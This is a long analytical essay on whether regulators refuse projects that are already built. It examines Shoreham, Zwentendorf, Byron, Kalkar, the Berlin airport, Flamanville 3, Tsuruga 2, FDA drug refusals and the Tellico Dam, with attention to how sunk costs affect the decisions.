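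The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988), in text sent to a Long Island resident who had written about Shoreham, described a smaller change than newspapers had reported. They had said it abolished a requirement for state and local participation. The 1980 rules already had an exception for plants that missed the planning standards, and in 1986 the Commission had ruled in the Shoreham case that it had to consider a utility's own plan. The new rule spelled out how to judge such a plan.

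Sunk-cost pressure is a plausible explanation for the timing, since a company has more to lose from a local refusal once it has built a plant. Opponents' lawyers, Harmon & Weiss (1987), told the commissioners that the amendment's sole purpose was to clear the way for Shoreham, Seabrook and any other reactor in the same position. The NRC replied that the rule was general, but conceded that it currently mattered only to those two plants' licence applications. In its summary of the rule, the NRC also stated that Congress had not meant a local refusal to block "substantially completed nuclear power plants".

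The NRC denied that economics had motivated the rule. It cited a 1980 law in which Congress allowed licences based on a utility's plan so that companies would not be "penalized" for the inaction of local governments. The agency admitted that "penalized" could refer either to economic costs or to fairness. There is a real fairness argument, similar to Humphrey's, because LILCO had built under a federal permit before the NRC introduced standards that other governments could prevent it from meeting. Congress also knew what was happening, since in August 1987 the House of Representatives voted 261–160 against an amendment to stop the rule from applying to the two plants.

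The written safety standard did not change. A utility still had to show that people would have adequate protection, and the NRC acknowledged that a local refusal might make this impossible at some plants. But the presumption made adequate protection easier to prove, and the NRC adopted it when two finished plants needed that help. One would expect this if past spending influenced a regulator that is not allowed to weigh costs openly, but also if the commissioners simply believed that no county would abandon its residents in an accident.

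Massachusetts, New York and several other opponents challenged the rule in court. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld it in September 1988 in *Massachusetts v. United States* (printed in the Environmental Law Reporter in 1989). The judges thought it reasonable to predict that officials would use the only plan available. They also rejected the claim that the rule let the NRC weigh a utility's costs, partly because the agency had specifically denied that motive. Brennan had relied on a similar assurance in 1961. But the court reviewed only the text of the rule, so opponents could still challenge how the NRC applied it to a particular plant.

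Seabrook went on to operate commercially. Dukakis had less to bargain with than Cuomo, because he governed a neighbouring state and did not control the rates of the plant's main owner, a New Hampshire utility.

### A settlement, then a licence

States could not overrule the NRC on radiation safety, but they controlled electricity prices. In September 1987 New York's Public Service Commission refused LILCO a rate increase. An industry lobbyist later told the Los Angeles Times, in *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant*, that he took the refusal as a warning that LILCO would not get its increase if Shoreham got its licence. The utility was close to bankruptcy. In March 1988 the state-created Long Island Power Authority bid unsuccessfully for the whole company.

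Accounts of the settlement give different dates because it took more than a year to complete, while LILCO was still pursuing a federal licence.

| Date | The state and LILCO | Federal licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1988 | Agreement in principle to close the plant | |
| 23 September 1988 | | Licensing board finds for LILCO on emergency planning |
| October 1988 | | Appeal board cancels the resulting authorisation for full power |
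| 28 February 1989 | Cuomo and LILCO's chairman sign the agreement | |
| 20 April 1989 | | Commission grants the full-power licence, 4–0 |
| 28 June 1989 | LILCO's shareholders approve | |

The May 1988 agreement depended on several approvals, some from the state legislature. LILCO therefore kept asking for a licence to protect itself in case the deal fell through, but promised not to run the reactor above its test level if it got one.

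The appeal board's October ruling set the plant back but did not reject it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback in License Quest*, the appeal board held that the licensing board had lacked the authority to throw New York, Suffolk County and the town of Southampton out of a case about an evacuation drill, and that emergency-planning issues remained open.

Six months later Shoreham became the first American plant licensed on the basis of a utility's own emergency plan, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The 4–0 vote is limited evidence that the Commission was willing to approve a finished plant, because LILCO had already signed an agreement to close Shoreham and the commissioners could expect their vote to expose nobody to an accident. However, the Commission had adopted the 1987 rule before there was any such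 agreement.

Richard Kessel, who fought the Shoreham plant and later ran the power authority that took it over, told Bolger and Twarowski that without the deal the plant "would have operated commercially". He had a part in the outcome and may have been inclined to stress the deal's importance. But a law-journal article, *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, also describes the purchase as New York's response to its failure to prevent a federal licence. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that it was "widely believed" that the NRC would license the plant once it was finished, whatever state and local governments did. The NRC did license it, but the plant still closed.

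Federal licensing still helped the opponents by taking so long. LILCO spent about five years with a finished plant that earned nothing from electricity sales while lawyers argued about evacuation. With a quick approval, it would have had much less reason to negotiate. Shoreham went through two of the four outcomes described earlier, first a delay and then a withdrawal by an owner with full permission to operate.

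### Who paid for Shoreham

New York bought Shoreham for one dollar. In return, the 1988 agreement guaranteed LILCO rate increases of 5% in each of the next three years, with up to seven more years possible. By April 1989 the Los Angeles Times was describing a decade of annual increases. LILCO would also get a large tax write-off. The state's negotiators hoped this would restore the company's credit rating and let it refinance $2 billion of debt more cheaply.

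New York could not forbid LILCO to run Shoreham, so it used the deal to make closure the better choice for the company. If LILCO rejected the deal and ran the plant, it would depend on state officials who controlled its prices and wanted the plant closed. If it closed the plant, those officials would let it charge more.

LILCO's customers paid most of the bill. Bolger and Twarowski report a 3% surcharge for 30 years. Twenty years after the deal, 16% of every electricity bill on Long Island was still going towards the power authority's $7 billion debt, about half of which came from Shoreham. Local residents also lost the plant's payments to the school district, which had covered about $32 million of a budget of roughly $40 million. Customers paid for an idle plant, much as the NRC's lawyers had assumed in 1981.

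While the NRC was still deciding whether the plant could open, it let LILCO run low-power tests that made closure more expensive. The reactor never produced power for sale, but running it had made it radioactive. The 1988 agreement put the cost of decommissioning at more than $400 million, and *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012) gives a later estimate of nearly $1 billion. In 1994 the power authority also paid a Philadelphia utility $45 million to take the fuel for use in its own reactors.

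### How Austria's voters got the decision

Austria's conservative People's Party was in government when officials approved Zwentendorf in the late 1960s. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats gave the final go-ahead in March 1971. The historian Christian Forstner tells the story in a chapter of *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020). The government chose an Austrian and German consortium over a Swedish company whose bid it considered the best, partly to let Austrian firms prove themselves. The builders received their permit and broke ground in spring 1972. They took four years to finish the reactor, according to *Before the Referendum*, a history on the plant's website.

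Opposition was local at first and became national around 1975. The government gave way easily on its planned second nuclear station, at Stein/St. Pantaleon. In April 1975 the trade minister announced a provisional freeze on construction for economic reasons. In September 1976, two days after the Swedish Social Democrats lost an election partly over nuclear power, Kreisky extended the freeze until the problem of nuclear waste was solved. Austria may simply have needed a first plant more than a second, but the same ministers who gave up the unbuilt plant spent two more years trying to open Zwentendorf, which was finished and would also have produced waste.

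To defend the plant, the government organised debates between experts in ten cities, hoping to avoid the confrontations that West Germany had seen. Opponents took over several of the meetings and used the campaign to form a national organisation. The People's Party still favoured nuclear power, but in 1977 it withdrew its support for Zwentendorf on safety grounds, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* by the House of Austrian History. Kreisky did not want to open the plant on his own party's votes alone. In June 1978 he announced a referendum, which the Social Democrats' youth organisation had suggested.

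The conservation group Naturschutzbund adds in *40 Jahre Zwentendorf* that the government expected a clear yes. The group was part of the opposition, but its claim fits Kreisky's promise to resign if he lost the vote. A confident government could hope that the vote would force the People's Party to share responsibility for the plant.

### What permits did Zwentendorf have?

Zwentendorf certainly had permission to be built, but it is less clear whether it also had a complete operating licence. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE claims in *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the plant held every permit it needed by June 1978. Heinz Stockinger, who wrote this account twenty years later, had helped coordinate the campaign against the plant. He was well placed to know, but opponents had a reason to stress how close the plant had come to opening.

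Austrians voted on whether a bill on the peaceful use of nuclear energy and the start-up of Zwentendorf, which parliament's lower house had passed on 7 July 1978, should become law, according to Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. So even if the licensing authorities had finished their work, politicians had added another late approval step and left the decision to the public. Because of the vote, Austria's safety officials didn't have to show whether they were ready to approve or refuse the plant.

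### Money in the campaign, and the result

Supporters of Zwentendorf appealed to past spending and warned about electricity shortages. PLAGE recalls "We can't waste all that money!" as their strongest argument. According to the Österreichische Mediathek, a national sound archive, radio coverage shifted within a year from the dire consequences of leaving the plant idle to an increasingly emotional argument about nuclear waste.

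On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Nearly half of those who voted were willing to open it, but nobody knows how many of them would have supported it before construction. The no votes are also hard to interpret, because some conservatives who liked nuclear power probably voted no because they wanted Kreisky to resign. In a later article, *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, PLAGE questions how much this mattered and asks whether it is a legend.

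Forstner puts more weight on turnout. Only 64.1% of eligible voters took part, compared with 91 to 92% in the parliamentary elections of the 1970s, so the Social Democrats had failed to mobilise their own supporters. The result also varied widely by region. In Vienna 55.4% voted in favour, while in Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, 84.4% voted against. People in Vorarlberg had already been marching against a reactor planned across the border in Switzerland. The plant might well have opened if Vorarlberg had been less hostile or if Kreisky had kept quiet about resigning. The result is therefore a poor guide to how voters generally treat a finished project.

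### Seven years of trying to reverse it

Kreisky lost the referendum but stayed in office. In December 1978 parliament banned the production of electricity from nuclear fission, with no votes against. The law could be changed only by a two-thirds majority in parliament followed by another referendum. Politicians who had argued for months about whether to open the plant could agree on the ban because the public had already decided.

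After losing the referendum, the owners pushed for a second one and kept the plant and its 200 employees ready for operation, according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. Several attempts to repeal the ban failed, the last in 1985 under Chancellor Fred Sinowatz. In March of that year, the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. The owners had already given up on Zwentendorf before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 hardened Austrian opinion against nuclear power.

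Zwentendorf had cost about 5.2 billion schillings to build. The better-known figure of 14 billion, or roughly €1 billion, also includes the eventual liquidation and maintenance, including the expense of keeping the plant ready after voters had rejected it. It therefore greatly overstates what Austria had spent by the time of the referendum.

Zwentendorf's owners recovered some of their money. They sold the fuel to the United States, and the plant became a store of spare parts for West German reactors of the same type and a training site for nuclear engineers. Both uses were easier because nobody had ever started the reactor. Shoreham's owner had to pay someone to take its fuel, even though that reactor had run only at low power.

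### Outside decision-makers and a shared loss

People outside the licensing agencies stopped both plants. Austria's voters had never approved Zwentendorf, and Suffolk County and Governor Cuomo had not issued Shoreham's construction permit. They could reject the plants without the embarrassment that Douglas expected a licensing agency to feel.

Austria's two main parties fit this explanation only partly. The Social Democrats approved the plant in 1971 and then defended it, as Douglas would have predicted. But the People's Party, which had backed the project in government, opposed its start-up once in opposition. Politicians seem less bound by their past approval of a project when someone else would have to answer for its failure.

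Many people also shared the loss in both cases. Publicly owned companies held Zwentendorf, half by the national electricity company, which the federal government controlled, and half by seven regional utilities. Construction cost about 1,000 schillings per eligible voter, and no private firm faced ruin. At Shoreham, the plant's private owner, LILCO, was at risk of bankruptcy until New York moved most of the burden to customers and spread it over decades. Without some such arrangement, Cuomo would have been asking LILCO's managers to bankrupt their own company.

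Spreading the loss can also encourage developers to build before approval, much as the prospect of a second loan encourages poor projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. But LILCO's experience gave other utilities little encouragement to do so, since the company came close to bankruptcy before it got any help.

Two plants that closed cannot show how often finished plants close. When New York and LILCO reached their agreement in 1988, the Los Angeles Times noted that American utilities had cancelled more than 100 nuclear plants since work on Shoreham began. None of those other plants had got as far as generating tests. A company that cancels a plant saves the remaining construction cost, which shrinks as the plant nears completion. Evidence that safety regulators themselves can refuse a nearly finished plant has to come from other cases, such as Byron, where a licensing board at first withheld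 the licence.

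## Have regulators themselves refused finished projects?

Regulators quite often delay the use of a finished project, but they rarely block it for good. The best-documented American case is Byron, the Illinois plant whose opponents took their argument about momentum to Judge Posner. On 13 January 1984, the NRC's licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for the plant. TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984) reported that Byron was nearly complete, at a cost of $3.4 billion, and called the refusal unprecedented in the agency's history. Thirteen months later, Byron had a full-power licence.

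### Why the board said no

The board had ruled for the company on seven of the eight disputed issues, according to the *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision*, a draft that one of the parties wrote for the board. The eighth was quality assurance, the checks a builder uses to confirm that work important to safety is sound.

NRC inspectors had examined Byron in 1982, after finding serious problems at Zimmer, an unfinished plant in Ohio. They found no serious construction defects at Byron, but the contractors could not prove that their inspectors were qualified. At Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, three of the nine personnel records they checked had no evaluation sheet, and another had no record of examinations or work samples, according to NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984), which prints the appeal ruling. At Hunter, the piping contractor, two of seven records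 were inadequate. A former Hunter inspector testified that supervisors had told staff to ignore misplaced pipe supports and leave them out of their reports, and had promised that someone would deal with them once the system was complete.

An unqualified inspector may pass a bad weld. The opponents' lawyers conceded that nobody had found an uncorrected defect that mattered to safety. The board still refused the licence, because the company had the burden of proof and could not rule such defects out.

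The board denied the licence so that the company could appeal immediately. It could have kept the case open while it waited for more evidence, but it thought a delay would be unfair with construction so close to completion. It called denial the "least harsh" of the appropriate remedies, and wrote that the company seemed to be catching up with its quality problems and might still get a licence. The state of the plant therefore influenced only how quickly the board gave the company a decision it could appeal.

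### A rule that makes final refusal rare

On 7 May 1984 the NRC's appeal board agreed with part of the decision. It held that a licensing board had to withhold a licence as long as there was legitimate doubt about whether the plant was properly built. It rejected the company's arguments that the doubt did not justify a denial when nobody had found an actual defect, and that NRC staff could settle the remaining questions outside the hearing.

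But the appeal board also held that the licensing board should not have denied the application outright. To deny it, the licensing board would have had to find that the company could neither fix the failings in its quality checks nor overcome them well enough for anyone to judge the plant. It had made no such finding, so the appeal board sent the case back for another hearing.

This rule is sensible, since it would be odd to reject a sound plant over missing paperwork, but it also makes a final refusal very unlikely. An owner with billions of dollars in a plant will pay for almost any test or repair that might save it, and nearly all building faults can be repaired with enough money. Past spending can therefore affect the outcome even if it doesn't sway any officials, because it gives the owner a plant worth saving.

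### The reinspection test

Commonwealth Edison had started to recheck the work in March 1983, ten months before the denial, and its final report came out a month after it. The programme worked like this:

1. For most contractors, the company took every fifth inspector from a list in order of certification. The NRC's inspector at the site added at least three more for each contractor.
2. Properly certified inspectors re-examined the safety-related work that each of these people had checked in their first 90 days, wherever they could still reach it.
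3. An inspector passed if the second examiner agreed with at least 95% of the original decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90% on subjective ones. The only subjective matter was the visual examination of welds.
4. If an inspector failed, the company rechecked the next 90 days of that person's work. After a second failure it rechecked everything else the person had done in that area and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

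The results appear in the appeal board's later ruling, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. Every sampled inspector from Hatfield, Hunter and a third firm, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, met the 95% standard, but five fell short of 90% on welds. Four had done no later inspections, so the company tested substitutes, who passed. The fifth, from Pittsburgh, failed a second time. The company then rechecked the rest of his accessible work and tested all his colleagues who had inspected welds that were still accessible, and those colleagues passed.

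An inspector could be wrong about one dimension in twenty and still pass, so somebody also had to decide whether the errors mattered. Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed Byron, assessed them and concluded that none was significant for design or safety. The company repaired every fault that violated the engineering code for pressure equipment, but only some of the others.

A one-in-five sample will usually reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a few bad inspectors. Suppose a contractor had 50 inspectors, two of them incompetent. A random sample of ten would miss both about 64% of the time. The results are therefore decent evidence that most inspectors knew their job, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

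### Pressure or proper repair?

The licensing board said it was satisfied on 16 October 1984, and the NRC issued a low-power licence 15 days later. The appeal board affirmed the decision in December, and the opponents did not ask the commissioners to review it.

There is a fairly strong case that this properly repaired a gap in the evidence. The company had designed its programme before the denial, and the programme could produce failures, as the Pittsburgh inspector found. The company asked for a different panel to hear the new evidence, but the appeal board sent the matter back to the panel that had refused the licence. The effort was also large, involving "a couple hundred-thousand re-inspections" over close to a year, as an NRC official told the commissioners, according to NRC's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Byron-1* (1985).

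The opponents had some good objections, though. Cassel and Wright pointed out that Hatfield and Hunter had rechecked their own work. Their witness, Professor Dev Kochhar, objected that the second examiner could know what the first had found. The programme skipped two of the 11 kinds of Hatfield work it could have covered, and five of the 48 kinds at Hunter. One of the company's experts admitted under cross-examination that he could not infer from the February report alone that the two firms' work was adequate.

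The licensing board refused to hear some of the opponents' expert evidence on how to design a better programme. The appeal board found no harm in this, because most of the excluded evidence had no bearing on whether the inspectors were competent. That is true, but the appeal board had itself chosen competence as the question, and inspectors' competence is only indirect evidence that a building is sound.

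Sargent & Lundy was also in an awkward position, because it was judging the importance of faults in a plant it had designed, and NRC inspectors had separately raised concerns about its design work. James Keppler, who headed the NRC's regional office, told the commissioners that the design had enough margin that the equipment did not need changing. The engineering company Bechtel came to a similar conclusion after reviewing three systems. The staff did not accept everything, however. Large shock absorbers on the steam generators had to be replaced because they did not meet their specification.

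NRC commissioners disagreed openly about pressure to license finished plants. In May 1984 Commissioner Victor Gilinsky accused the agency's staff of running "legal interference" for Shoreham's owner, after the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, met privately with senior officials to discuss the case. Palladino replied that he had only asked why licensing took so long and had prejudged nothing. The quarrel was about Shoreham, but Palladino also chaired the meeting that approved Byron's full-power licence nine months later.

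That licence, printed in NRC's *Facility Operating License* (1985), granted five exemptions from NRC rules. One concerned radiation protection in the control room during an accident, and the company had until July to modify the ventilation there. In its Shoreham order of May 1984, the Commission had said that exemption decisions should take account of the stage a plant had reached and any financial hardship, although the safety findings should not. Byron's licence states that the exemptions would not endanger life or property and were in the public interest. It does not explain how anyone weighed the public interest, so there is no way to tell whether the company's investment counted.

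On balance, Byron seems to have got its licence because the owner filled a gap in its safety case, rather than because officials gave in to sunk-cost pressure. It is good evidence that officials can withhold a licence from a $3.4 billion plant until such a gap is filled, but much weaker evidence that they would have kept refusing if the reinspection had turned out badly, because they never had to make that choice.

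### Kalkar: withholding the last permit

The fast breeder reactor at Kalkar comes closer to a final refusal. Construction ran from 1973 to the mid-1980s and cost about 7 billion marks. German law divided approval into a long series of partial permits, which the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia issued under federal supervision. The state granted the construction permits, then withheld the last permits, which the owners needed to load the fuel and run the reactor.

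The federal government still wanted the Kalkar plant and ordered the state to cooperate. In 1990 Germany's constitutional court held that the state had to follow federal instructions. By then the owners had been paying for years to maintain an idle reactor, and political support for breeder reactors had mostly gone. The federal research minister announced the end of the project in March 1991, and the reactor never ran.

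The Social Democrats governed North Rhine-Westphalia throughout, so the party that issued the early permits also withheld the last ones. Douglas would have expected it to defend its record, but the state could block the plant without absorbing the loss, because the federal government and the electricity industry had paid for most of it. The Chernobyl accident had also given the state's ministers a good public reason to change their minds. Strictly speaking, the state delayed Kalkar for years until the owners withdrew, rather than refusing it.

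### Berlin's airport and a district building office

Berlin Brandenburg airport was due to open on 3 June 2012, but its owners cancelled the opening on 8 May because they could not show that the terminal's fire protection worked. The building office of the surrounding district, Dahme-Spreewald, had to approve the terminal, and it would not accept a stopgap in which staff would operate some of the fire doors by hand. The smoke extraction system turned out to have much more serious faults. The airport finally opened on 31 October 2020, and the project cost around €6 billion, roughly three times the early estimates.

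A small local office had held up a project owned by the federal government and the states of Berlin and Brandenburg. However, it delayed the opening only until repairs were made, and nobody seriously proposed leaving the terminal empty for good. The office could insist on repairs because they were possible, and because the alternative was to let millions of passengers a year use a building that might fill with smoke. The delay also did not leave Berlin without an airport, since the older ones, Tegel and Schönefeld, stayed open.

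### Flamanville 3: two faults, two answers

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, responded differently to two faults in the same reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy. The French utility EDF began building the reactor in 2007 and expected to spend €3.3 billion. In January 2014 it installed the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Tests on similar forgings then showed that the steel in the vessel's lid and base contained too much carbon, which can make it less resistant to cracking. ASN made this public in April 2015.

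By then EDF could not have replaced the base without tearing out much of what it had built. In October 2017, after long mechanical testing, ASN concluded that the vessel was safe to use on condition that EDF carried out extra checks during operation. EDF could not show that it could make those checks on the lid, so ASN told it to fit a new one by the end of 2024. ASN later extended the deadline because the reactor was starting so late.

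The second fault was in eight welds in the main steam pipes, where the pipes pass through the reactor building's double wall. EDF wanted to start the reactor and repair the welds afterwards. In June 2019 ASN told it to repair them first. EDF estimated that this would cost €1.5 billion, raising the total to €12.4 billion. The reactor did not supply electricity to the grid until December 2024.

ASN was strict about the parts that EDF could replace or repair and lenient about the one that it could not. Sunk-cost pressure would produce that pattern, but so would good engineering judgement, because the tests may have shown that the base was strong enough, while the welds fell short of a standard on which the safety case depended. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what ASN would have decided if it had found the same carbon in a base still at the forge. It might well have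 told the manufacturer to make another, since that would have cost far less.

### Tsuruga 2: a fault nobody can repair

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart on 13 November 2024 because its owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out movement in a geological fault under the reactor building. This was the first refusal under the safety rules that Japan adopted in 2013, after the Fukushima disaster.

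At Byron, a board could deny a licence outright only if the company had no way to overcome the problem. Tsuruga 2 nearly meets that test, because nobody can repair a fault in the bedrock or move a reactor off it. The authority, founded in 2012, had also never approved the site, so it had no earlier decision of its own to defend.

The refusal of Tsuruga 2 is only weak evidence about pressure from unrecovered construction costs. The reactor had earned its owner revenue for 24 years, from 1987 to 2011, and had been idle for 13 years when the decision came. The company had also damaged its credibility by altering geological records submitted for the review. It has said that it wants to apply again, so the refusal may not be final.

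### Why drug regulators refuse so often

In medicines, refusal after heavy spending is an ordinary event. A company pays for years of trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, before it asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a drug. Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs*, examined 302 drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The outcomes were:

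| | Number | Share of all 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first attempt | 151 | 50% |
| Refused at first, approved later | 71 | 24% |
| Still not approved | 80 | 26% |

Among drugs that regulators first refused and later approved, the median delay was 435 days. Regulators often refused drugs because the right dose was uncertain or the trials had measured the wrong outcome.

The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and counted 46 of them (84%) as first-time approvals. That share excludes drugs the agency refused and has not since approved. On the same basis, the earlier study's figure would be 68% (151 of 222) rather than 50%. First-time approval has probably become more common, but by less than a comparison of 50% with 84% suggests.

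The FDA can often refuse finished projects, while nuclear regulators hardly ever do, partly because the FDA decides dozens of these cases a year. A regulator that sees one plant in a decade gains little from a reputation for firmness, but the FDA's next applicant is already running trials and will run them more carefully if the agency has just refused a weak application.

Drug development is also financed differently. Large drug companies have many products, and their investors price the shares knowing that most candidates fail. A refusal may put a small firm with a single drug out of business, but it doesn't leave a region short of electricity or leave behind an idle plant that a million households must pay for.

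The law also makes it easier for the FDA to refuse, because the company has to supply substantial evidence that the drug works, and unclear evidence fails that test. Byron's owner lost in January 1984 under a similar burden of proof. When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company may answer them and apply again. Officials can refuse more easily when they don't have to believe that they are ending the product's chances. Nearly half of the drugs refused at first in Sacks and colleagues' study were approved later, so many FDA refusals were delays until repair, as at Byron and the Berlin airport. But 80 drugs, about a quarter of all the drugs studied, had not been approved by the end of the study, and no comparable group of finished power plants exists.

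Refusing a drug also wastes less than it seems to. The company's spending on trials mainly buys information, and if the trials show that the drug does not work, the refusal destroys no useful product. In terms of the worked example with the plant, the yield still to come may be close to zero, whereas a reactor with doubtful welds would still generate electricity.

### Aducanumab

The FDA does not always refuse a drug when the evidence is weak. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. It later reported that, with more data, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers considered whether the positive trial, given everything else they had seen, was good enough evidence that the drug worked. None of the eleven voted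 yes, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. It used a faster procedure, which allows approval based on a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure here was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted payment largely to patients in trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

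The FDA approved the drug on weak evidence after very heavy spending, but the spending probably wasn't the main reason. Patients' groups had campaigned hard for a treatment, no new Alzheimer's drug had reached the American market since 2003, and FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the company on its analysis. That closeness is a form of the momentum Douglas described. The FDA also switched to a different legal test, much as the NRC changed its emergency-planning rule while Shoreham and Seabrook were waiting for their licences.

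### What a count of refusals leaves out

Many owners give up before anyone refuses them. About a week after the Byron denial, the three utilities building Zimmer announced that they would convert it to burn coal. They had spent about $1.4 billion on a plant they had once expected to cost $240 million, according to TIME. In the same week, the builders of Marble Hill in Indiana abandoned their half-finished plant after spending $2.5 billion. The Midland plant in Michigan had cracked floors, and the state attorney general estimated its likely final cost at $6 billion. Its owner halted construction that July.

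It is unclear whether the cancellations of Zimmer and Midland should count as refusals. The NRC had found serious faults at both plants, and the owners had reason to fear a fight like Byron's, but they were also running out of money. *Midwest nukes tumble, rock industry*, a summary of an article from the time, blames the loss of investors' confidence on citizen opponents, whistle-blowers on the construction sites and quarrels between the utilities that shared the plants. It also says that share prices rose after the cancellations, so investors seem to have been relieved. Zimmer's owners had a better alternative than most, since they could reuse part of the plant.

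The existing lists differ even on formal denials. When the NRC's commissioners upheld the denial of a licence for Calvert Cliffs 3, an unbuilt reactor, opponents called it only the second denial ever for a commercial nuclear facility, in a press release carried by Common Dreams (2013). Utility Dive identified the only earlier one as a plant in Louisiana and added that the ruling was later reversed. That was a uranium enrichment plant whose owners had applied for construction and operating permission together, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services, L.P. (Claiborne Enrichment Center)* (1997). Both counts leave out Byron, although its denial was major news in 1984 and concerned a nearly finished reactor. None of the denials that stood was for a finished American reactor.

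The opposite error, approving a finished project that the regulator would have rejected at the planning stage, is harder to measure. Nobody appears to have counted such approvals, and as at Byron, the written decisions would give little sign of the error. A useful study would compare how regulators treat the same defect in parts still at the factory and in parts already installed, over enough cases that engineering differences could not easily explain a difference in treatment.

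## Do refusals survive courts and legislatures?

A refusal by a regulator or court may not stop a finished project. The Tellico Dam in Tennessee, two wind farms on Norway's Fosen peninsula and the Revolution Wind project off Rhode Island were complete or nearly complete when authorities ruled against them, but all of them still went into use.

### Tellico: stopped for a fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and sells power, began the Tellico Dam project on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a fish whose only known habitat was the stretch that the reservoir would flood. The government listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents of the dam sued the next year.

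The trial judge let work on the Tellico Dam continue. According to the judgment printed by Open Casebook, he could not conceive that Congress wanted courts to keep a completed dam empty because somebody had found a rare species the day before filling. An appeal court disagreed in January 1977, when the project was 90% complete, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who as a junior judge in the Fermi 1 case had insisted that officials could let a $50 million investment go to waste, wrote that Congress meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress had funded the dam every year, knowing that it threatened a rare fish, but the Court refused to treat a spending bill as an implied repeal of the Endangered Species Act.

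Congress then changed the test while the dam stood idle, much as the NRC did for Shoreham and Seabrook in 1987. Its 1978 amendments created a cabinet-level committee that could exempt a project from the Act. An exemption required five of seven votes and findings that no "reasonable and prudent" alternative existed and that the project's benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. If the committee failed to decide on Tellico within 90 days, the dam would be exempted automatically.

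### Did finishing the dam make sense?

The committee unanimously refused the exemption on 23 January 1979. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, proposed the refusal. He said the project was 95% complete, but even if one compared only the cost of finishing it with the benefits, "it doesn't pay, which says something about the original design".

He was relying on a staff report, which the Department of the Interior (1979) published with the transcript. The staff compared the reservoir with TVA's alternative of removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley for farming and recreation. Their estimates, in millions of dollars a year, were:

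| | Reservoir | Free-flowing river |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction and upkeep | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in other uses | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net result | −0.72 | −1.19 |

TVA objected to the third row because it had already bought the land and regarded the cost as sunk. The staff had the better argument, because TVA could still sell the land for about $40 million and would give that up by using it for either plan. A forward-looking comparison has to count value that a project would use up, as the earlier worked example did with equipment the owner could resell.

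The size of the charge is more doubtful. The staff converted the $40 million into a yearly cost at an interest rate of 10%, but used 6⅝% for everything else. At the lower rate, the land would cost about $2.8 million a year and the reservoir would have a yearly surplus of roughly $500,000. The Interior Department's wildlife officials had put the land cost lower still. Schultze's verdict on the nearly finished dam depended on a disputable choice of interest rate.

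The refusal to exempt Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act did not survive. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979) gives its legal grounds, which were that TVA's own report described a reasonable alternative and that the reservoir's benefits did not "clearly outweigh" it. The land charge was the same for both plans, so it did not affect the comparison. The staff's figures put the reservoir ahead by less than half a million dollars a year, without counting the value of the fish or of some 280 archaeological sites, most of which the reservoir would have flooded.

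Calling the dam "ninety-five per cent complete" also understated the remaining cost. GAO's *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (October 1977) reported that TVA expected to need another $13–19 million. By January 1979 the committee's staff put the remaining cost at $35.2 million out of $144.8 million, partly because the spillways had to handle a larger flood than the designers had allowed for. In an August 1978 draft report, summarised by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1978), TVA had conceded that none of the options it had studied would be worth starting "from scratch".

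### Congress overrules its own committee

*The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (1979), a legal commentary written soon after the vote, described the dam as "forced to bow to the endangered snail darter". The refusal lasted eight months. According to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*, Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers got Congress to exempt the dam from the Act. The exemption was a rider to a spending bill that President Carter signed in September 1979, and TVA closed the gates that November.

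Tellico helps to separate two explanations for why a project goes ahead, sound arithmetic and political pressure. At Sellafield the forward-looking comparison favoured running the plant, so an observer could not tell which was responsible. At Tellico the official comparison came out slightly against the dam, or close to even on assumptions more favourable to it, but Congress had it completed anyway. If past spending helped the dam, it did so mainly through politics.

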